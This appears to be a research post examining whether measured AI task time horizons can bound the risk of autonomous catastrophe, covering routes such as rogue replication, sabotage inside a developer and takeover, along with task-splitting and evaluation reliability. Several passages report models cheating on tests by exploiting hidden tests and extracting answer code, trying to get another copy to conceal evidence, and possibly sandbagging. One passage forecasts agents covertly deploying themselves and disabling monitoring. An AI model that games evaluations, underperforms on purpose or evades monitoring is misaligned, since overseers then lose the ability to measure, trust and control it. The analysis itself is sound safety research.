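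One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity, thought the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover. The investigator expected that within six months agents would be able to set up a covert deployment of themselves inside an AI company. The deployment might then disable the monitoring meant to find it, recruit newer models and spread as the company handed over more of its work. This would be a larger version of sabotage inside a developer, and again the company would supply the computers and build the stronger systems. The forecast extrapolates a long way from one incident, in which the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

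### The routes compared

The table sets out the four routes. Its entries on length are judgements, because no measurements exist.

| Route | Longest necessary task | Can agents repeat a failed attempt? | Do opponents react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up of AI research | Unknown; METR thinks a 20-hour horizon is too short | Yes, as part of ordinary work | No, the developer wants it to succeed |
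| Rogue replication | Unknown; METR thinks a 20-hour horizon is too short | Yes, through other copies, but failures leave evidence | Yes, including police and fraud investigators |
| Sabotage inside a developer | Possibly short | Only until someone notices | Yes, if the company is checking |
| Widespread cyberattack | Possibly short, apart from planning | Yes on separate targets, with less surprise each time | Yes, after the first damage |

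For the two routes that might need only a short operation, the main protections are monitoring, restricted access and quick repair. A developer who relied on the time horizon alone would leave these out of the safety case.

### Routes nobody has listed

Suppose someone did manage to time all four routes. The shortest of them still would not be R, because R has to hold for every route:

R = the smallest L(route), taken over all possible routes

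where L(route) is the length of the operation along that route. A list contains only some of the routes, and a newly discovered one can lower the minimum but never raise it. The shortest listed route therefore gives an upper limit on R. The argument needs a lower limit.

Setting a lower limit on the length of such an operation would require some general reason why shorter routes do not exist. One possible reason is that if a few weeks of skilled work were enough to kill 100 million people, one of the world's many capable and hostile people would probably have done it by now. This is decent evidence against short routes that a person could have taken, including those nobody has written down. It is much weaker evidence against routes that depend on advantages no person has had, such as running as thousands of copies or helping to build one's own successors. Sabotage and mass cyberattack both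 draw on such advantages.

Some catastrophes may not involve an operation. Sienicki and Sienicki include the permanent loss of human influence among theirs, and note that it could happen gradually as institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Nobody could estimate the length of that process in expert hours. A defender of the time-horizon argument could exclude it as not autonomous, but the argument would then cover less.

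METR assesses only its two precursors, so it does not have to claim that every route to catastrophe requires an operation of some minimum length. That is reasonable for an evaluator, but it gives up the main advantage of arguing from time horizons, which is that the argument also covers routes nobody has thought of. To cover those routes, a developer has to claim a minimum length even for routes it cannot describe.

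## Whether a long operation can be split into short tasks

Even if every autonomous catastrophe required 2,000 hours of expert work, a system with a two-hour horizon might still complete one as a thousand two-hour tasks. The argument's second premise is that something about the operation prevents it from being split this way, and neither the forecaster nor METR gives much evidence for that.

### Total labour and irreducible length

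METR does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one long task, since people could easily split them up. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts is not a long task either, since many readers could each take some of the text. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before.

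It therefore makes sense to compare a horizon only with irreducible length, the length of a task that nobody can divide into shorter tasks done separately, and not with total labour. The commenter who proposed the cyberattack scenario illustrated the difference with a billion words of fiction, which would take a person a million hours to write at a thousand words an hour. AI systems could already write that much in 2025, but nobody would have said they had a horizon of centuries.

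Steps that must be done in order can still be easy to divide, so serial human labour, which *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* equates with the time horizon, is not quite the same as irreducible length. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks this takes just over a million moves, and each move depends on the one before it. But anyone who knows the procedure and can see the current position can make the next move, so a new player could take over at any point.

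What makes work hard to divide is how much a newcomer has to learn before taking over. Suppose a job takes L hours and n people do equal stretches of it one after another, each needing c hours to catch up. Then

longest stretch = L/n + c

and however large n is, the longest stretch never falls below c. For the Towers of Hanoi, c is a few seconds. For an unfamiliar body of code it can be large, as METR found when outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers over the same jobs.

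In ordinary organisations, people leave long projects and their successors are usually useful within weeks or months, which suggests that c is seldom as long as a year. The commenter doubted that a catastrophe must include a year-long task that cannot be split. They guessed that systems with reliable one-month horizons would be no more limited by task length than people are, and saw a small chance that one-week horizons would be enough.

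A working month is about 170 hours, a twelfth of the forecaster's 2,000, but the commenter wrote of *reliable* horizons and the forecaster used the 50 per cent horizon. If reliable means 80 per cent, and the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, a one-month reliable horizon corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of five to six months. The commenter's month therefore cuts the forecaster's requirement to about half, and the commenter's week cuts it to about a ninth. The commenter's figures are guesses, as is the forecaster's floor, but the commenter was estimating the right quantity.

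### Why the pieces need checking

Splitting an operation into stages creates more points where it can fail. If an operation has ten stages and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, it completes all ten about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5^10). If a reliable check shows whether each stage worked, and the agent can try each stage up to four times, its chance of completing one stage rises to 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten rises to 52 per cent. The agent needs fewer than two attempts per stage on average.

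The improvement depends on the check. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and m the share of failures that the check lets through. With up to four attempts, the chance that a stage ends with sound work is

p × (1 + x + x² + x³), where x = (1 − p)(1 − m)

because x is the chance that an attempt fails and the check catches it, which is the only case in which the agent tries again. For ten stages with p at 50 per cent, this gives:

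| Check on each stage | Attempts allowed | Chance that all ten stages are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Misses half of the failures | 4 | 1.7% |
| Misses a tenth of the failures | 4 | 25% |
| Misses no failures | 4 | 52% |

Splitting a long task may even lower the chance of success if the pieces aren't checked. By METR's fitted curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task 26 per cent of the time and a one-hour task 66 per cent of the time, but eight independent one-hour tasks would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that an agent working on a single long task can notice and repair its earlier mistakes, which it can't do once it has handed a faulty piece to someone else. With a perfect check and four attempts at each piece, all eight short tasks would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

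Agreement between repeated attempts can sometimes substitute for an outside check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi, more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each agent handled a single move. For every move, the system collected answers until one led by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that seemed unreliable.

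Suppose that a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand. With no voting, the chance of finishing even the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, is about 36 per cent, and the chance of finishing the twenty-disk one is effectively zero. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, and wrong answers always agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of choosing the wrong move is

q^k / (p^k + q^k)

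where p is the chance that one answer is right and q the chance that it is wrong. With a lead of three votes, that is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is then about 0.1 per cent. The puzzle is admittedly artificial, since a short computer program can solve it.

Voting and retrying both assume that each attempt has an independent chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on this, because the model failed every attempt at about a third of tasks near its horizon. If an operation has ten stages drawn at random from such a mixture, the chance that none of them comes from that third is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent, and repeated attempts cannot raise the chance of completing the operation above that. The 52 per cent figure is therefore too optimistic for an agent that relies only on repeated attempts.

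An agent can do better by finding a different way to do a stage. If each stage can be done in three ways, and the agent has an independent two-thirds chance of being capable of each, the ceiling on its success rate rises from 1.7 to about 69 per cent. But somebody has to notice that one way won't work and think of the alternatives, which is harder than trying again.

### One agent working from notes

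A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a job outgrows the window, the agent loses track of any earlier work it has not written down. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe how they kept an agent on one project for ten days by never letting it depend on its own memory. The project was to reproduce a published result about training AI models by reinforcement learning, at two model sizes.

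A timer started a supervising session, which read a short file on the state of the project, decided what to do next, rewrote the file and stopped. This happened 211 times, and the session's context was wiped 47 times. The supervisor delegated the work to 438 worker sessions, each with a written brief, and was allowed to read at most forty lines of any log. Before any large expense or claim, a separate reviewer with no knowledge of the earlier conversation examined the plan and the evidence.

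The written plan helped the workers speed up training. Three workers without supervision had cut the large model's training time to 958 seconds per step but could not explain why it was still so slow. The supervisor then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and sent a new direction every half hour, and a single worker cut the time to 180 seconds per step. In the formula above, the supervisor reduced c by telling each worker only what it needed to know.

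The 30 reviews found seven critical problems. In one case, the reviewer found a way to satisfy the project's automatic test without solving the task. In another, a planned rule for stopping a run would have compared that run with a temporary dip in the competing run. An agent that divided its work the same way but skipped the reviews might have finished just as quickly with a worthless result.

One person attended once a day over the ten days. The agent raised 25 questions with them, and nine decisions were reserved for them. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof rather than a benchmark. The project is good evidence that notes can keep work going through many interruptions, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do with nobody to ask.

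### Teams of agents under a coordinator

The largest projects split into short tasks are in mathematics, where people formalise proofs by rewriting them in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The formal version has to include the steps that published proofs leave out because experts find them obvious, as well as any earlier results the proof relies on that nobody has formalised yet.

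Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, was a well-known target for formalisation. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one mathematician held a five-year grant to formalise it. Five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours, or five times the forecaster's minimum for a catastrophe. The grant is a budget, not a measurement of the time taken, but it indicates that the total labour is well over a year.

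Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with a much larger team, according to Martin and colleagues' *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, Axiom Math finished an even bigger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

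| Project | Agents | Time | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | The one-line goal, a coordination platform and occasional priorities |
| Fermat, repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 60 statements to prove, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | A detailed plan, continuing direction and help with a flawed step |

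According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean for the first Fermat proof apart from the goal. Their comments on priorities could be as brief as a suggestion to finish one theorem soon. However, the agents had a simplified account of Wiles's argument to follow, and they built on Lean libraries that other people had written.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They recovered after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of every statement to be proved and the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each proof was in its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work. The final proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13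 million lines, or about 440 lines per theorem.

Before the agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not whether an unproved statement is true or worth proving. These reviews caught several false statements that would otherwise have wasted a lot of work.

In the repeat, one lead agent directed 999 helpers without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. Martin and colleagues gave them ordinary programming tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The agents used a third as much text as the first team and produced a proof a seventh as long. The 47 proved lemmas made the job somewhat easier than the original, but the slightly newer model used in the repeat did not need a special-purpose coordination platform.

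The hierarchy that Martin and colleagues kept may matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer. They have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear chain of command. A proof suits the first arrangement well because each theorem is a request and each accepted proof is an answer.

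These projects show that an operation can require far more total labour than a system's horizon and still be within its reach. They are weaker evidence of how short the horizon can be. Nobody has published a horizon for the model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody has timed the longest single piece of the proof. If, for illustration, that piece would take a person 100 hours, then splitting shortened the longest task by a factor of at least 100. A factor that large would reduce the forecaster's margin from 1,000 to 10.

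### How far mathematics resembles a harmful operation

A formal proof is close to the ideal case in the table above. Lean accepts essentially no invalid proofs, checking a proof takes little work compared with finding it, and a failed attempt harms nothing. A system with a short horizon depends on such easy checking to do long tasks, but many other kinds of work are harder to check. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

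Harmful operations contain parts of both kinds. An agent that breaks into a computer finds out immediately whether it has got in, which helps to explain why the intrusions of 2026 got as far as they did. But an agent trying to stay hidden gets no such signal, so it may believe for weeks that nobody has noticed it and then lose everything in an hour, too late to repeat the stage that went wrong.

Failed attempts can also alert opponents. If each failure has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the operation and ending it, the arithmetic is the same as for a check that misses one failure in ten, and the chance of completing ten stages falls from 52 to 25 per cent. If half of failures expose the operation, the chance falls to 1.7 per cent. A perfect check does not prevent this, because the agent and its opponents learn of the failure at the same time.

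An opponent can also undo the way the work was divided. When investigators freeze an account or a company changes its passwords, the notes of every agent relying on the old arrangement go out of date. The team has to repeat the work of catching up, c, after each such move, and agents that have not heard about the change may work against those that have. This is the best reason to think that rogue replication is harder to split into short tasks than a mathematical proof is, since a theorem stays proved.

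But the attack on Hugging Face went on for six days, so opponents do not always react in time. An operation only needs to be divisible into short tasks until the other side responds.

### Whether planning is itself the long task

A defender of the time-horizon argument can accept all this and reply that splitting up an operation takes work of its own. Somebody has to make the plan, fit the finished pieces together and notice when the plan is wrong, and these jobs may need a single agent that has followed the whole operation. If so, the required time horizon depends on how long the planning takes, however short the other tasks are. Of the obstacles to a mass cyberattack, the commenter thought only planning resembled a time horizon.

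The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups gives this reply some support. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 people and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents, which draws on 139 papers and books. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, people had divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks before the agents started. A lead agent then broke the hard arguments down further, and any agent that found an unproved prerequisite passed it to another agent.

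The plan contained a mistake. One important step was the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lets mathematicians infer what a whole group is like from the structure of its subgroups. Axiom had based its version on a proof that John Walter published in 1986, and the agents found a counterexample to a claim in that proof. A newer proof existed, but using it would have meant formalising many more results. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and the mathematicians devised another route based on a theory Solomon published in 1976. The agents then proved the new theorem that this route needed.

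So the agents noticed that the plan was wrong, and people worked out what to do about it. The error was easier to notice than it would be in other kinds of work, because a false claim in a formal proof eventually fails to compile. A false assumption in a business plan, or in a plan to evade the police, can look sound until the plan fails.

The first Fermat proof is better evidence for planning by agents. On the fourth day, an agent checking a lemma that another had expected to take a few days saw that the proof depended on a major theorem the project had rated as months of work. It found a shortcut that worked for the curve they needed but did not prove the lemma as stated. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. Their estimates were poor, but this did little damage when every agent could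 look up what remained to be proved.

In both projects, the general approach to the proof came from mathematicians who had found it decades earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved a major open problem in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. These agents had no finished proof to divide into tasks, so they had to find the approach as well as the steps. If the proof holds up, agents can plan on that scale, at least in a field where a wrong approach does little harm.

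The reply is therefore plausible for operations that allow only one or two attempts at a plan and give little feedback before the end. Even for those, it doesn't establish a required length of 2,000 hours. A capable person may need only a week or a month to make a good plan for a year's work, and can write it down. Defending a longer figure would require showing that the planning takes most of a year and that nobody could share it. Neither version of the argument includes an attempt to show this.

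### When a person does the dividing

If a person plans the work, assigns the pieces and judges the results, that person can make the AI's longest task as short as they choose. Axiom's project worked partly this way, with engineers and mathematicians directing the agents throughout. People can divide harmful work among models as easily as useful work.

The forecaster's argument leaves out the case where a group of people plan the operation and use the model for the parts it does well. This restriction is legitimate, but it is easy to forget when somebody quotes the conclusion. A short horizon may be some evidence that a model will not run a harmful operation by itself, but it is no evidence that such a group will not run one with the model's help. A developer needs other grounds for that part of a safety case, such as safeguards against misuse.

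The restriction also leaves an intermediate case, in which people divide up the work but intend no harm. Staff at an AI company already break long projects into tasks, assign them to agents, review the results and combine them. If an agent tried to sabotage such a project, the forecaster would have to count the sabotage as autonomous because no person intended it, even though staff did the long-running work of dividing and coordinating the project. The length that matters here is that of the work the agent must add to its assigned tasks, including what it must do to keep reviewers from noticing.

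## Whether the measured horizon is an upper limit on ability

The argument's third premise is that a system's real horizon on software is no longer than the measured one. Without a trustworthy horizon, even a good estimate of the longest task in a harmful operation isn't useful. Testers can show that a system has an ability by watching it succeed, but to show that it lacks one they have to reason from its failures, which can have causes other than inability. The task may be faulty, the scaffold may be poor, or the system may have cheated or failed on purpose. There may also be too few tasks hard enough for the system to fail.

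In the formula for the remaining margin, k is the factor by which the real horizon exceeds the measured one. The premise holds if k is 1 or less. If k is larger, the argument can still hold, provided that someone can roughly estimate k and the margin is wide enough to allow for it.

### Horizons in late 2026

Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

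A working week is about 40 hours, which is where Rein's heuristic put the start of concern in 2025, and twice the 20 hours that METR treated as safe for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors. The forecaster's floor of 2,000 hours is still about 50 times the measured horizon, down from 1,000 times in 2025. If the measurement were five times too low, the floor would be only 10 times the true horizon, compared with 200 times in 2025.

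METR publishes a 95 per cent interval with most horizons, which it computes by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time. An argument that needs an upper limit should use the top of that interval, since the real horizon could easily lie above the central estimate. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from METR's own reports.

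| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 2,000 hours divided by the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 340 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 50 |
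| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | less than 1 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the central estimate of the time horizon a little more than doubled, while the top of the interval rose more than fivefold. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and writes that the tests can barely distinguish between strong models in this range.

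A model may also have no measured horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its published measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators may not have measured a developer's strongest system.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer separate strong models. The fitted curve still yields a horizon, but the horizon then comes from extending the curve past the tasks that were there to pin it down. The success formula from the start can be turned round to show how badly this behaves. If an agent's success rate on tasks of length t is S, then

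h = t × (S / (1 − S))^(1/b)

Take tasks of 16 hours and a slope b of 0.8, within the usual range:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 27 hours |
| 70% | 46 hours |
| 80% | 90 hours |
| 90% | about 250 hours |

If all 31 long tasks in METR's January 2026 suite took 16 hours, solving three more of them would raise the success rate by about ten percentage points. Near the bottom of the table, that increase would raise the horizon from 90 hours to 250.

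In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR checked whether the task suite was limiting the measured horizon by constructing a composite agent, which matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that looked faulty. The suite could therefore register horizons several times longer than the model's 2 hours 42 minutes, so that figure was not just the ceiling of the test. METR noted that the composite overstates the ceiling, because it selects the luckiest agent on each task after the fact and may include cheating. The ceiling could have been lower than 10 hours.

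The tasks that remain unsolved at the top of a benchmark are often broken. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing the seven problem tasks raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or about 28 per cent. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faults had not held back the newer model more than GPT-5. But METR inspected only failed runs, so it could find only mistakes that had lowered the score.

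The January suite was meant to reduce the uncertainty, and for a short while it did. When METR (2026) re-measured Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But changing the tasks also moved the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR attributed most of these shifts to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. Anyone who had treated the old figure as an upper limit for GPT-5 would have been 76 minutes too low by the new estimate.

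Within weeks, METR described the larger suite as "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. As models solved more of the hard tasks, the choice of statistical method mattered more. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming extreme when there is little data. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier ones by less. In May, METR added the early version of Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

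In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone.

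It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results looked roughly on trend and Anthropic had shared a small amount of further evidence that supported this conclusion. The judgement may well be right, but it is an expert opinion about the model's place in a sequence of models. The third premise requires a measured upper limit, which Mythos 5 didn't have.

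The November suite's longer tasks should restore some of the lost range. The amount restored depends on how many of the longest tasks current models still fail.

### What to do with runs that cheat

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in several ways. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

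METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave the horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave the horizon of over 270 hours. METR also tried discarding them, but that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, and the upper end of its interval was 11,400 hours, or nearly six working years.

Each of these rules involves a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Evaluators who mark a run as a failure assume the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while those who count it as a success assume it could. A model may cheat on a task within its ability because cheating is quicker, and the final score doesn't distinguish this from cheating on a task it couldn't have solved.

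An inability argument can't simply rely on METR's usual rule. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but it gives the lowest of the three numbers, so it is the least cautious choice for an upper limit. Cheating may also be part of the ability in question, since a harmful operation has no rules to break and an agent can succeed by getting around a safeguard. But a bug in METR's test is weak evidence that a bank or a data centre has a similar one, so counting every cheat as a full success probably overstates the agent's ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that leaves k anywhere between 1 and 24 or more, a range too wide to set a practical limit.

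Cheating was already a problem a year earlier, though a smaller one. METR ran a monitor built on GPT-5 over 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 27, and human reviewers judged 14 of those to be real cheating. The same monitor had caught 95 per cent of known examples of cheating by other models. Counting the 14 runs, about 4 per cent of the total, as failures cut the horizon from around 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

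METR's estimate of five and a quarter hours, which allows for both the cheating and the seven faulty tasks, had an interval reaching 17.4 hours. METR thought even this was far from concerning. On those figures k was about 2, which is well within the forecaster's 1,000-fold margin. METR's own margin was smaller. If k were also about 2 for later models, METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes would rise to 26 hours, above the 20 hours METR relied on but below 40.

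METR believes that cheating rates also depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks. Rerunning the disputed tasks with the rules spelled out could therefore be a partial remedy, though it would help less with a model that breaks clear rules than with one that exploits vague rules.

### Token budgets and scaffolds

Weak elicitation understates a model's ability. METR first runs a new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix the causes of spurious failures. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set so that the tuning doesn't inflate the score.

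METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the largest budget it had given any model. To check whether a larger budget would have helped, METR recalculated the horizon at smaller budgets, counting every run that had not finished within the budget as a failure. The horizon rose only modestly beyond about 5 million tokens, so simply raising the limit would probably have changed little.

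Scaffolds made a bigger difference. The model's horizon was less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, or about a third of its horizon in METR's scaffold. A simpler scaffold that condenses earlier work when the context window fills up also seemed to do worse than METR's. METR could not run all three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it suspected that Codex suited a different way of working than METR's tests require.

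When METR moved its tests to new software in January, GPT-4o and the OpenAI model o3 both showed a small but statistically significant drop in performance. METR took that as reasonable evidence that the older setup had elicited slightly better performance from these two models.

The results are reassuring about METR's competence, since its scaffold beat the alternatives, but they raise doubts about the premise that a measured horizon is an upper limit on ability. If a poor scaffold can cut a model's horizon by two-thirds, a better one than anyone has tried might lengthen it. A published horizon is only the best result among the scaffolds the testers had, so strictly it is a lower limit. It becomes a plausible upper limit only when many capable people have looked for improvements and stopped finding them, and a pre-release evaluation is too short for that. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,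 and partway through, OpenAI announced a bug in the supposedly final version.

METR's checks also varied the tools and memory of an agent attempting one task at a time. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was stuck until it got a better platform for dividing up the work, and a token-budget curve for a single agent would not show that kind of gain. This measurement gap is the same weakness as the one about splitting, so a developer who included it under both s and k in the margin formula would count it twice.

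### Failing on purpose

These are all accidental errors in testing, but a model might also underperform deliberately. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise one of its tasks as a test, so METR asked whether the model had used that knowledge to underperform.

The direct evidence came from the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts. Thirty were from scenarios that could lead a model to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let somebody die, 20 were from tests of strategic deception, and 31 were from the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench. METR staff read the first group and ran a monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of which proved on reading to be false alarms. In earlier trials it had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples of sandbagging.

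A small amount of sandbagging could have gone unnoticed in the 51 clean transcripts. Suppose the model had deliberately held back in one run in twenty, and the monitor was as good at catching real sandbagging as the artificial kind. The chance that all 51 would be clean is then (1 − 0.79 × 0.05)^51, about 13 per cent. If the model held back in one run in fifty, the chance is 44 per cent. Even that little sandbagging might be enough to lower the measured horizon substantially. Re-marking 14 of the 385 runs had already cut the horizon by more than a quarter, and a model that deliberately failed the same number of runs on long tasks would have the same effect.

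METR relied more on indirect arguments. It had OpenAI's assurances, it knew of no incident in which a similar system had tried to hide general programming ability, and GPT-5's scores on other benchmarks showed the same mild improvement.

Consistent results across tests are good evidence against clumsy sandbagging, in which a model fails one suite and passes another. They are weaker evidence against sandbagging by a model that knows roughly what people expect of it and aims for that. METR argued that the model probably lacked the ability for such careful deception, since results from earlier models suggested that its 80 per cent horizon would not exceed two hours. A sandbagging model could have faked low reliability too. METR mostly avoided circular reasoning by relying on the record of previous models, whose limits users had seen for themselves, but this argument gets weaker as models improve.

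Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group that tests models for safety, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The model may have been less aware of the tests, but OpenAI's own system card raised the possibility that it noticed them and had learned not to mention it.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and reported it, though the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it would worry more about a future model that looked much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. It thought that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that a test before release, like the one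 used to measure a horizon, could not settle it.

### The human times

Errors in the human times change the number of hours assigned to a task but, unlike the other errors, do not affect the record of successes and failures. Typically about four people attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29 per cent of the January suite, or some 66 tasks, and used an expert's estimate instead. The gaps are worst for the longest tasks, where they matter most, and METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

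ErnestScribbler calculated how this uncertainty in human times affects the horizons. It widened the intervals by 14 per cent, which is small next to the intervals in the first table. A systematic error would matter much more. If METR's times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Doubling times stayed within 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, as expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on METR's logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

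Dividing and multiplying a 40-hour horizon by the factor of 2.3 gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. If the horizon is 92 hours, the forecaster's margin falls from 50 to about 22.

Nobody has timed the harmful operation. The 2,000 hours is a guess about skilled people in general, so it won't share whatever bias METR's contractors have. If the contractors were slow and equally slow contractors had timed the operation, both numbers would be too large by the same factor and the ratio would still be right.

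The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, so the measured horizons of the best models would be too low, and the error would grow as models improve. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background that professionals bring to their normal work. Most of the long tasks have expert estimates instead of measured times, so neither side can demonstrate much about them.

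### Whether real work is harder than the tests

METR generally responds to such worries by arguing that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice, so even a horizon that is somewhat too low can serve as a rough upper estimate. The evidence on this is better than it was in 2025 and mostly supports METR.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, including the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in the same month that its models did worse on tasks its own staff gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

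Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the two companies to calculate the length of real task their models could complete 80 per cent of the time. As Faisal summarises the results, it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, so the gap had been widening.

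If k were really one thirty-third, nearly every error discussed so far would be irrelevant. But the comparison is less direct than it looks, because METR did not measure the METR-style figures for those models. They are converted from Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks. Naam also answers an objection about impossible tasks, which matters especially at 80 per cent. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible for anyone, no system can reach 80 per cent success at any task length.

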